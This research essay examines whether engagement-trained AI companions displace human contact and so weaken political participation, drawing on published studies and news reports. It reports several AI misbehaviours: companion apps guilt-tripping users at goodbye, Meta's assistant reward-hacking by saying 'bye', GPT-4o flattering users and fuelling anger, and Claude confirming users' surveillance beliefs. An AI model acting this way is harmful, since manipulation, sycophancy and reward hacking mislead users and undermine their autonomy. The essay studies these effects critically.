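The clearest documented case of engagement training in a chatbot comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's methods and states that the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is. The language model used, GPT-J, is tiny and crude by present standards, but the method doesn't depend on the model's size.

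The company labelled past replies automatically. One scheme counted a reply as good if the user kept talking, and another did so if the user didn't press the button for a different reply. A reward model learned to predict these labels. The chatbot drafted four replies to every message and showed the user only the one with the highest predicted score. The company tested three reward models for thirty days on separate groups of new users and compared the results with those of a chatbot that had no reward model.

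| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting replies that keep users talking produced the longest conversations but retained the fewest users after a month. Users who ask for a different reply are showing dissatisfaction, so selecting replies that avoid such requests is closer to training for satisfaction. This method retained about twice as many extra users and hardly lengthened their chats. A company that wants loyal customers therefore has some reason not to make each evening's conversation as long as possible. The difference may be slight for the tenant, since an app that never keeps her up late can still take up her evenings for a month.

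By 2025 some companion apps were also delaying people who tried to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Human coders judged whether the companion's reply was manipulative, for instance by making the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or by hinting at something interesting still to come. They found manipulative replies in 59 per cent of conversations on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

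To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. Those who got a plain farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those told that the chatbot had one more thing to say before they left stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained the extra engagement after the one-more-thing message, and anger explained some of the extra messages under every tactic. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra engagement. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations where people replied to a manipulative goodbye, they said again that they wanted to leave, so counting those replies as success would reward a chatbot for annoying its users.

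In the experiment, such goodbyes raised engagement, at least among paid participants who had just met the chatbot. The audit of the apps recorded what companions write but did not establish why they write it. Several of these apps host characters that users create, so a character may be clingy because a user wrote it that way. The figures also only loosely fit a simple explanation based on incentives. Chai carried advertising and had published a method for maximising engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that used them.

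### Training on users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, learns from its users' approval. The paper measures approval by the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that people can attach to the chatbot's replies, which users gave to about 0.1 per cent of messages. Han and colleagues chose this measure of satisfaction partly because it predicted engagement. When the share of messages that a new user gave hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher.

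Researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict Love reactions, and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the assistant, weighting the Love score at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, with helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The rate of Love reactions rose by 9.7 per cent in the version with a Love weight of 0.1 and by 28 per cent in the version with 0.3, with some of the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Helpfulness scores fell by 4 and 16 per cent respectively. The assistant became more cheerful, and the Love reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

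The assistant also learned to say "bye" more often. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing the word were twice as likely as others to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.8 per cent in the aggressive version, which sometimes used it with people who had just started chatting. Both Love-trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline reply ends by asking what is on the user's mind, but the reply with the higher Love score drops that question, adds that tough times pass and offers a list of resources.

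This is nearly the opposite of what the invented scores produced for the tenant. On this evidence, an assistant trained on Love reactions might comfort her, mention the tenants' association and say a warm goodbye. Han and colleagues called the goodbyes "reward hacking", meaning the model exploits a quirk in the score, and suspected that they could harm long-term engagement. Training for satisfaction can therefore conflict with training for engagement, and the premise's phrase "engagement or satisfaction" covers products that would treat the tenant quite differently.

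OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update released on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

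OpenAI traced part of the problem to training. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that the chatbot's memory of past conversations made the effect stronger. Later research makes that plausible, since Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that a stored user profile made several models more inclined to agree, though not GPT 5.1.

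OpenAI's decision to release the model then added to the effect of the training. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but that OpenAI released it because users rated it well in A/B tests, which compare versions on live users. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". User ratings were enough to lead OpenAI to a harmful product, without engagement as a target. Experiments are needed to show how this kind of flattery changes what people then do, since a model that fuels anger could as easily have led the tenant to shout at her landlord as to stay at home.

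### Approval and disempowerment

The largest study of whether users approve of conversations that may harm them is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, two of them at Anthropic. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers had AI models read the transcripts to protect users' privacy. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest for potential harm, from "none" to "severe". When the larger model's grades were checked against human grades, over 95 per cent were within one level.

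By their definition, people are disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgments that aren't authentically theirs, or act against their own values. Transcripts rarely reveal someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each:

- *Reality distortion potential* means that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In severe cases Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED".
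- *Value judgment distortion potential* means that the user hands moral verdicts to the AI, for example by asking whether a partner is abusive and accepting the answer without further thought.
- *Action distortion potential* means that the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values. Some people asked what to write to a romantic interest and sent the scripts word for word.

The paper gives a political example in which someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead her about what lives there, talk her out of caring about it, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

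Severe cases were rare. Severe reality distortion potential was the most common kind, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion potential daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about society and culture, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software, the most common subject. Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations. In 0.018 per cent, they seemed to have acted against their values, and they often made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

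The researchers then examined more than half a million conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. It was well below average when users had apparently acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own.

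That contrast is the closest the data come to showing a gap between satisfaction and reflective endorsement, since people seem to approve of misleading replies until they notice they were misled. But the researchers identified the harmful actions partly by users' expressions of regret, so low ratings in those cases are unsurprising. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Some users may have wanted to hand over a decision and been right to do so.

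Users' higher approval of disempowering replies would matter most if training made models give more of them. To test one way this could happen, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such replies and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An Anthropic preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then picked the best. Picking from more candidates selects more strongly for the preference model's score, but it neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering replies by much. Selecting on raw thumbs-up data might have raised it. Among rated conversations, the share with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't say whether the cause was new models, different users or a greater readiness to confide.

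The tenant's conversations would probably get a grade of "none" or "mild" on this test. The chatbot's information on housing law was accurate, she never asked it for a moral verdict, and she didn't send the one letter it drafted. By design, the study measures outcomes within a conversation and excludes underlying capacities, such as political agency. A single transcript also can't show how someone spent their evenings over a month. The low rates are good news about delusions and scripted break-ups, but they are little evidence of whether anyone missed a tenants' meeting.

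### What developers say they optimise for

Developers deny that they want to hold people's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Tracking return visits is different from training on them, but a company that tracks them while deciding which version to keep is selecting for engagement to some degree.

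Journalists have given a harsher account. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI pushed ChatGPT towards higher engagement and specifically optimised it to increase interaction. Both accounts could be accurate if the company changed its practice, but outsiders can't check whether it did. User feedback is also only one part of training. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often train models on synthetic data based on written statements of how the model should behave. A written rule could in principle override users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

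Companies have commercial reasons both to prolong use and to limit it. Subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising give a company reasons to keep its users, and De Freitas and colleagues infer from this that companion apps have an incentive to delay goodbyes. But their final experiment found that the same tactics made people more inclined to leave the app for good, speak badly of it and think the company legally liable. The neediest and most coercive messages had the worst effects. OpenAI argues that people subscribe when ChatGPT helps them. Under a flat monthly fee, a user who talks for four hours a night also pays the same as one who gets an answer and goes out, but costs more to serve. These are stronger reasons to avoid annoying or exhausting users than to avoid a pleasant dependence, which doesn't lead users to complain or cancel.

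The premise that AI companions are built for engagement is, taken broadly, true of some important products. Chai selected replies for predicted engagement. Meta trained versions of its assistant on users' heart reactions and tested them on the public. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training and let favourable user tests outweigh its testers' doubts. All three companies disclosed this themselves. Outsiders have only inferred that the makers of other companion apps train for engagement, based on how the apps earn money and how their characters say goodbye. The claim that today's leading assistants learn to prolong conversations is also only an inference. Meta's experiment is a reason not to assume it, because the assistant learned to end conversations when it was trained on users' approval.

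The tenant's subscription would earn the company the same amount whether she spent Thursday evening in the chat or in a neighbour's kitchen, as long as she renewed it. If she used a free app funded by advertising, the company would lose a little revenue when she spent the evening in the kitchen.

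## AI companionship and contact with people

The second premise is that chatbots like the tenant's replace some of their users' contact with other people. Her Thursday evening in the chat matters to the argument only if it kept her from somebody. She wasn't seeing her neighbours anyway, so in her building the chatbot can at most have displaced a conversation she might otherwise have had. Nobody can count such conversations for one person, but with enough people, researchers can give some a chatbot, or take AI away from others, and see whether they spend more or less time in company.

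### How many people use AI for company

In May 2026 the polling firm YouGov surveyed about 4,000 American adults who use the internet. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, classed 27 per cent of them as people who use AI for emotional or social purposes. The share was highest among those aged 30 to 49 (38 per cent) and lowest among those aged 65 and over (14 per cent). Two-thirds of the people who used a chatbot every day were in this group.

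Figures for young people are at least as high. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises parents about media, reported in 2025 that 72 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds had tried an AI companion and about half used one at least a few times a month. In France, *L'IA émotionnelle, un ami qui vous veut du bien ?* (Hoibian, 2026) found that 23 per cent of people under 40 used AI for psychological support or as a friend or lover.

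Estimates of how common AI companionship is depend on whether a survey measures use or emotional attachment. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* cites a survey in the United States and Britain in which nearly 80 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship. In the same survey, fewer than 10 per cent of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate.

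Studies that count messages instead of people find far lower rates of social use. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues analysed 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and found that only 1.9 per cent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, while more than three-quarters involved practical guidance, looking things up or writing (cited in Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). OpenAI's analysis of nearly 40 million interactions also found that social use was a small part of the total (reported in Nolan, 2025, *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*).

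The low and high figures can both be right. Suppose ten people each send 100 messages a month, and three of them use six of their messages to talk about a marriage or a bad day. Thirty per cent of these people use the chatbot for company, but only 18 of the 1,000 messages, or 1.8 per cent, are personal. Sorting messages by topic also misses some companionship. The tenant's questions about notice periods would count as practical guidance and her draft letter as writing, even though she opened the app because she was furious and had nobody to tell.

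The amount of companion-like talk also depends on the product, and it is common on Character.AI. Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues surveyed more than a thousand of its users for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-Being* (2026). Many described their chatbot as a friend, companion or partner, even when they gave another main reason for using it. A figure for ChatGPT is therefore a poor guide to Character.AI, and neither product's figure gives the rate for conversational AI as a whole.

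Good data on time spent with AI companions are scarce. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 people sent more than 300,000 messages, about eleven per person per day, but people in a trial may not behave as they do at home. The maker of ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults, told Axios that users average 50 interactions a day. ElliQ also reminds its owners to take their medicine and contact other people. Personal agents that message first make such counts harder to interpret, because an exchange is no longer evidence that the user sought company.

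### Replacing, adding or preparing

An AI companion could replace human contact, either by taking up time people would have spent with friends or by meeting a need they would otherwise have turned to friends for. It could instead add to human contact by filling hours when nobody else is available. Or it could prepare people for contact by letting them rehearse a difficult conversation or calming them down before one.

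If AI companions replace contact with people, users should see less of others when they start using one and more of others when they stop. If companions add to that contact without replacing it, starting or stopping should make little difference. If companions prepare people for contact with others, those who start using one should see more of others, perhaps after a delay.

The evidence that chatbots can prepare people for human contact comes mostly from products built for that purpose. Axios describes a Stanford study in which adults with autism practised conversation with a specialised chatbot called Noora and developed empathy skills that carried over to real encounters. People could use a general assistant in the same way, but most who chat to one late at night aren't doing it for practice.

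More evidence supports the idea that companions add to contact. The people whom Garofalo and Vecchione interviewed turned to chatbots after a work meeting, before a date or when they couldn't sleep, including at hours when few friends would want a call. Sara Megan Kay, who calls her Replika companion her husband, had spent years trying and failing to get what she needed from the people in her life. "We're lonely, not stupid," she told Axios. For young people, the alternative is often another screen. Six in ten of Gallup's respondents said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, so an evening with an AI companion may replace time on apps such as TikTok more than time with friends.

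Hoibian's survey of 3,000 people in January 2026 found that users of emotional AI were more likely than average to see relatives and friends in person and to feel that they belonged to several communities. People with an AI lover were no more likely than others to be single or live alone. But 40 per cent of users said they always or often felt alone, compared with 18 per cent of non-users, and users more often reported tension and quarrels with people close to them.

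So the typical user isn't socially isolated, but the survey can't rule out that AI reduces people's social contact. Use was highest among people under 40, Parisians and professionals. These groups may go out more than average regardless of their AI use, and they might go out even more without it.

Gallup also found that people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but warned that it could not tell why. Perhaps lonely people turn to AI, or perhaps AI keeps people from making friends. Something else, such as moving to a new town, could also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and that those who did had lower well-being. This could be true even if chatbots had no effect on well-being, because people who were already doing worse may be more likely to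 seek their companionship.

Following the same people over time separates causes from effects better than a single survey does, because researchers can see which change came first. The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for twelve months, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes. Loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for companionship, and such use predicted later loneliness, which is why PsyPost used "may" in its headline, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*. This method still can't exclude a separate cause of both changes, such as a divorce in the spring that leads to more chatting by summer and more loneliness by autumn.

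### Giving people a chatbot

Chatbots relieve loneliness in the short run. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), the effect depended on how the chatbot behaved. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, a chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect, and a helpful but unempathetic one had a small effect. Fifteen minutes with a helpful, empathetic and cheerful one left people feeling significantly less lonely, on a par with talking to another person. The relief recurred when people talked to such a chatbot every day for a week.

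This is good evidence that the comfort is real. The second premise, however, is about what people do with the rest of their week.

In a longer study, lasting two weeks, Ruo-Ning Li, Dunn and colleagues compared a chatbot with human company. They divided first-term university students, nearly 300 according to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), into three groups. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, another texted a chatbot that the researchers had designed to act as an ideal friend, and the third wrote a daily sentence in a journal. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among students who texted a fellow student, but by only about 2 per cent among those who used the chatbot or the journal.

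According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Li suspects that people also need to give support, which a chatbot never requires of them. Students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended, so some of them gained an acquaintance.

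The chatbot did no harm in this trial. These results suggest that a student loses nothing by chatting to one instead of writing a diary, but misses most of the benefit of texting a classmate. Because Li and colleagues decided who texted whom, they could measure the effect of replacing a person with a chatbot but not how often people do so by choice.

Two other trials looked for effects on people's social lives and found none overall. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers asked 183 people to either text a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on participants' relationships, though people who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

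The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab was larger, but everyone in it had a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether having one at all makes a difference. Participants used ChatGPT by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and talked about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Neither the voice nor the topic significantly changed their loneliness, their contact with real people, their emotional dependence on the chatbot or their problematic use of it. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, but this may only be because unhappy people chat more.

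The largest experiment did find harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) studied French adults, 12,365 of them according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. They asked half to have at least one conversation a day about personal matters with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. By the end, the AI group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate dinner alone more often and spent less time in person with friends and family.

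They also rated the conversations as pleasant. A company that asked them for a thumbs-up would probably have got one, and its satisfaction data would not have shown the lonely dinners at all.

This result fits the idea that AI companions replace contact with people better than it fits the alternatives. It also reflects participants' counts of their meals and meetings, not only their feelings. In their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), Fréget and colleagues had reasoned that AI might either strengthen people's relationships by helping them cope or become a convenient alternative to seeing anyone.

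The cause is less certain. Fréget and colleagues also suggested that talking about personal problems every day could encourage rumination, in which people go over their troubles without resolving them. The control group had no equivalent task, such as writing about their own troubles each evening, so the experiment can't separate the effect of talking to AI from the effect of dwelling on oneself for a month. Li's study did include a journal for comparison, and students did no worse with the chatbot than with the journal. Fréget and colleagues also didn't read the conversations and relied on participants to report how often they had them.

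The harm could be small even though the effect is statistically clear, because the study was designed to detect very small differences. The plan assumed that 8,000 people would finish, enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, which is less than a third of what researchers conventionally call a small effect.

### Taking AI away

Zhao and colleagues instead paid regular users to stop. Economists had earlier used this design, called a deactivation experiment, to study Facebook. It suits a technology that most people already use, because new users are becoming hard to find and may react differently from people with settled habits.

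Between May and July 2026, the researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for fourteen days and a control group of 319 to go without for one day. Having the control group give up AI for a day made the study's aim harder to guess. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. The extension could have missed someone who used a different chatbot on a phone, but the researchers also asked participants whether they had cheated.

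Few of these people used AI mainly for companionship. About 84 per cent said they used it most often for productivity, a fifth had never used it socially, and only 3.2 per cent of the topics in their past conversations were relationships or personal reflection.

The table compares the two groups' changes from before the break, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of the longer break | Statistically significant? |
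|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

The gap in time spent socialising did widen significantly as the two weeks went on. General mood and well-being hardly changed.

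An effect of 0.10 is small. If a person of average loneliness took the longer break, she would end up less lonely than about 54 per cent of the control group instead of 50 per cent. Any effect on loneliness is still striking, because these people had given up a tool they used mostly for work and errands.

Their written answers suggest how this happened. About 8 per cent of answers mentioned turning to people when they would normally have asked AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. About 9 per cent mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, and 19 per cent described seeking out more interaction generally. However, 42 per cent described little or no change, and another 9 per cent described worse or mixed social interactions.

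The time freed by the break doesn't seem to explain much of this. The break reduced loneliness no more among people who had used AI for hours a day than among lighter users, but it helped more among people who had held their accounts for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. Plausibly, long-standing users had stopped asking other people for things, and people lose touch more by taking their questions to AI instead of each other than by spending time in the chat.

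These results call for caution because participants knew they had given up AI and reported their own loneliness and social contact, so some may have noticed improvements because they expected them. Also, about 86 per cent of those on the longer break completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the control group, who stood to earn a bonus of $5.71 instead of $80. If the control participants who left were less lonely than those who stayed, the break would look more effective than it was. A separate check that adjusted for the uneven losses gave similar results.

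The statistics also leave room for doubt. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.30 and found one a third as large. The p-value for loneliness, 0.028, implies a plausible range from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero. They also changed their main method of analysis after registering a different one, though they report that the original method gave estimates of similar size. OpenAI helped fund the payments to participants, but The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* notes that, according to the researchers, the company had no role in the design or analysis.

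These flaws are common, and the finding has some independent support. The French experiment added AI and the American one removed it, and their results agree. If rumination alone explained the French result, participants in the American experiment probably would not have felt better after giving up AI help with emails and spreadsheets. Because the two experiments have different weaknesses, they are more persuasive together than either is alone, but neither has established how large the effect is or whether it lasts beyond a few weeks.

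Zhao's results may understate what happens when everybody uses AI, because the participants stopped while their friends and colleagues carried on. A man who gives up AI can ask a colleague for help with a report, but the colleague still has an AI assistant and no reason to ask him anything in return. If the whole office stopped, they would ask each other for help. On the other hand, two weeks without AI is a novelty, and people might later find other ways to avoid asking each other, such as using a search engine.

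The experiment also complicates the argument about engagement. Zhao's evidence suggests that an assistant can displace human contact by answering well, without flattering users or delaying their goodbyes. The tenant's first question, about how notice periods work, is the sort of question people used to ask a neighbour. Even if a company stopped training for engagement altogether, its product could still make asking the neighbour unnecessary.

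Training may also affect how people experience contact with each other. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying over Time* (2026), by Lujain Ibrahim, a co-author of the deactivation study, and other colleagues, reports the effect described in its title. If that finding holds up, a sycophantic assistant saves people the trouble of asking a friend and also makes talking to the friend feel like hard work.

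### Who is most exposed

A person with a large family and a busy office can lose a few conversations to AI without much harm, while someone who speaks to almost nobody has fewer to lose but needs each one more. The averages in these experiments combine both kinds of people, and all the participants had enough time and interest to answer surveys online.

Zhao's participants had relatives they could ask for recipes. Someone without such a network might gain nothing from a fortnight without AI, and for them a companion may be an improvement. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. He also quotes the bioethicist Nancy Berlinger's view that such conversations can't replace the richness of relationships but are "not nothing".

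Isolated people also seem to be at greater risk if they come to rely on chatbots. Zhang and colleagues found that, among Character.AI users, the link between companionship and lower well-being was stronger in people who used chatbots intensively, confided in them a lot or lacked support from other people. Together with Folk and Dunn's findings, this suggests that loneliness and chatbot use may reinforce each other. Zhang's evidence is only correlational, and people may confide more in a chatbot because they already have more problems. But isolated users also lack friends who might notice them withdrawing and call.

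Among young people, the exposed group is a minority. About 93 per cent of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who use AI as a companion must also have a friend they can meet. Young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship, though Gallup couldn't determine whether it supplemented or replaced their human relationships. Among young people with none of the kinds of friendship Gallup studied, the one characteristic that stood out was the lack of a trusted adult outside the family. A teacher or coach may therefore help a lonely teenager more than any change to a chatbot's settings would.

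None of these studies measured a political outcome, so judging whether a little more loneliness or a few lost conversations affect voting or organising requires separate evidence about social ties.

The tenant is between the isolated and the well connected. She has a job and a sister but knows no one in her building. A survey of her friendships would probably show nothing wrong. She wouldn't notice an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation in her week either, since it might amount to asking one question of a neighbour instead of a chatbot. If that question had been about the rent, she would have found out about the other letters.

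## How loneliness and social ties affect political participation

A neighbour who told the tenant about the other letters might also have invited her to a meeting. The third premise is that people take less part in politics when they lose conversations like this one. Most of the evidence on this comes from research unrelated to chatbots. Political scientists have compared how often lonely people and other people vote, and have run very large experiments on the effects of asking people to vote.

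### Loneliness and isolation

The UK government's *Research on the measurement of loneliness* (2025) defines loneliness as a "subjective, unwelcome feeling of lack or loss of companionship". Isolation means having few contacts, whether or not one minds. A widower who sees only his daughter on Sundays and likes his own company is isolated but not lonely. A student in a crowded shared house may still be lonely. The two conditions overlap less than one might expect. *Lonely Hearts, Empty Booths?* (Langenkamp, 2021) cites research in which social activity and close friendships accounted for only about 11 per cent of the differences in how lonely people felt.

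A companion could therefore reduce loneliness while deepening isolation. Psychologists cited by Langenkamp think that loneliness, like physical pain, has a purpose, which is to push people to repair their relationships or find new ones. If their efforts fail for long enough, they become wary of rejection and tend to withdraw. A chatbot that comforts someone every night may keep her from withdrawing, but it may also make her less inclined to ring a friend. After a year, she could truthfully report in a survey that she feels less lonely, even though she sees fewer people.

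Langenkamp and Stepanova (2024), in *Loneliness, Societal Preferences and Political Attitudes*, found that lonely people and isolated people both tended to trust others less and to doubt that their voice counts in politics, but lonely people were more willing than isolated people to volunteer and give to good causes. In *The Lonely Citizen Vs. The Isolated Citizen*, Marolla hypothesises that isolated people drop out of politics because nobody recruits them, while lonely people are drawn to populist parties that offer them an identity and take their grievances seriously. Marolla plans to test this by following the same Dutch people over several years. If this is right, an AI companion that leaves its user contented but isolated is more likely to lead them to stop voting than to become an extremist.

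### Who stays away from the polls

Langenkamp analysed surveys of 1,641 people in Germany and 1,431 in the Netherlands. For each standard deviation increase in loneliness, Germans were 4.1 percentage points less likely to report having voted in the last national election, and Dutch people 1.7 points less likely. In both countries they were also 3.9 points less likely to see voting as a civic duty. This weaker sense of duty accounted for about a fifth of the link between loneliness and voting in Germany, and slightly more in the Netherlands. Langenkamp adjusted for health, age, education, household size, club membership and how often people met friends, so the link is unlikely to simply reflect social isolation. Loneliness was not significantly related to interest in politics or attachment to a party.

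These surveys provide limited evidence because they include few non-voters, only 214 in the German sample and 133 in the Dutch one. Most respondents said they had voted, and some of them probably hadn't. The Dutch researchers measured loneliness a few months before the election, so not voting is unlikely to have caused the loneliness. Depression or general dissatisfaction could still have caused both loneliness and not voting, and Langenkamp concedes that a single survey can't separate their effects from those of loneliness.

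Bae (2025), in *Three Essays on the Political Consequences of Loneliness*, used British data that followed the same people over time. Those who were persistently lonely were about three percentage points less likely to vote. They also had a weaker sense of civic duty, were less satisfied with democracy and believed less strongly that the political system responds to people like them (external efficacy). They were no less confident in their own ability to take part (internal efficacy). They seem to doubt that the political system will respond to their views, and a chatbot that listens patiently is unlikely to change that.

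The three-point gap applies to persistent loneliness. The trials of AI companionship lasted a few weeks, so they can't show whether chatbots cause it.

Feeling useful may matter as well as feeling connected. *Perceived social contribution and its associations with political participation* (Reinhart, Turner and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 3,729 American adults, some from 1996 and the rest from just before the 2024 presidential election. People who believed they gave something of value to society were more likely to intend to vote and to seek out election news, and said they were more willing to engage in activism. In the older data, they also gave more money and time to political causes. The link with activism was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for political efficacy, but the links with intending to vote and seeking out news remained.

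The results are correlational, and intentions are a weak guide to behaviour. About 95 per cent of those who gave a clear answer in 2024 intended to vote, while only 64 per cent of eligible Americans did. But the finding suggests that companionship may relieve loneliness and still fall short if it doesn't make people feel useful. Driving a friend to the hospital gives someone a reason to feel useful, whereas people rarely have to help a chatbot.

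### Why lonely people may protest more

In a larger study, *The Issue of Loneliness for Democracies*, Langenkamp (2022) argued that lonely people would avoid political acts that offer no company, such as voting, and be drawn to acts that do, such as demonstrating with people who agree with them. The study used survey data collected from 166,815 people in 34 mostly European countries between 2006 and 2014. The table shows how the share of people who performed each act changes with a one-standard-deviation increase in loneliness, and with the same increase in how often people see friends, relatives or colleagues. The changes for petitions and demonstrations are approximate conversions from the study's regression coefficients.

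| Act | Share who did it | Lonelier by one standard deviation | More social contact by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted in the last national election | 77% | −1.9 points | +0.9 points |
| Signed a petition in the past year | 21% | −0.3 points | +2.3 points |
| Contacted a politician or official in the past year | 14% | −0.2 points | +1.9 points |
| Demonstrated in the past year | 6% | +0.2 points | +1.1 points |

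The directions of the associations fit Langenkamp's theory, although loneliness had no significant link with working for a party or action group, one of the most social forms of political participation. The sizes of the associations matter more for the argument about chatbots. Loneliness was more closely related to voting than social contact was, but for the other three acts the association with contact was several times as strong. A product that kept people from feeling lonely while they saw less of each other would therefore address the factor less closely related to every act except voting.

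Bae's study of several large American surveys also found that lonely people were less likely to register and vote, but more likely to protest, petition and boycott. The result for petitions contradicts Langenkamp's, and the search for company doesn't explain it well, since people usually sign petitions alone. Bae's explanation is that lonely people have more grievances. Perhaps lonely people have both motives, and the balance differs between countries.

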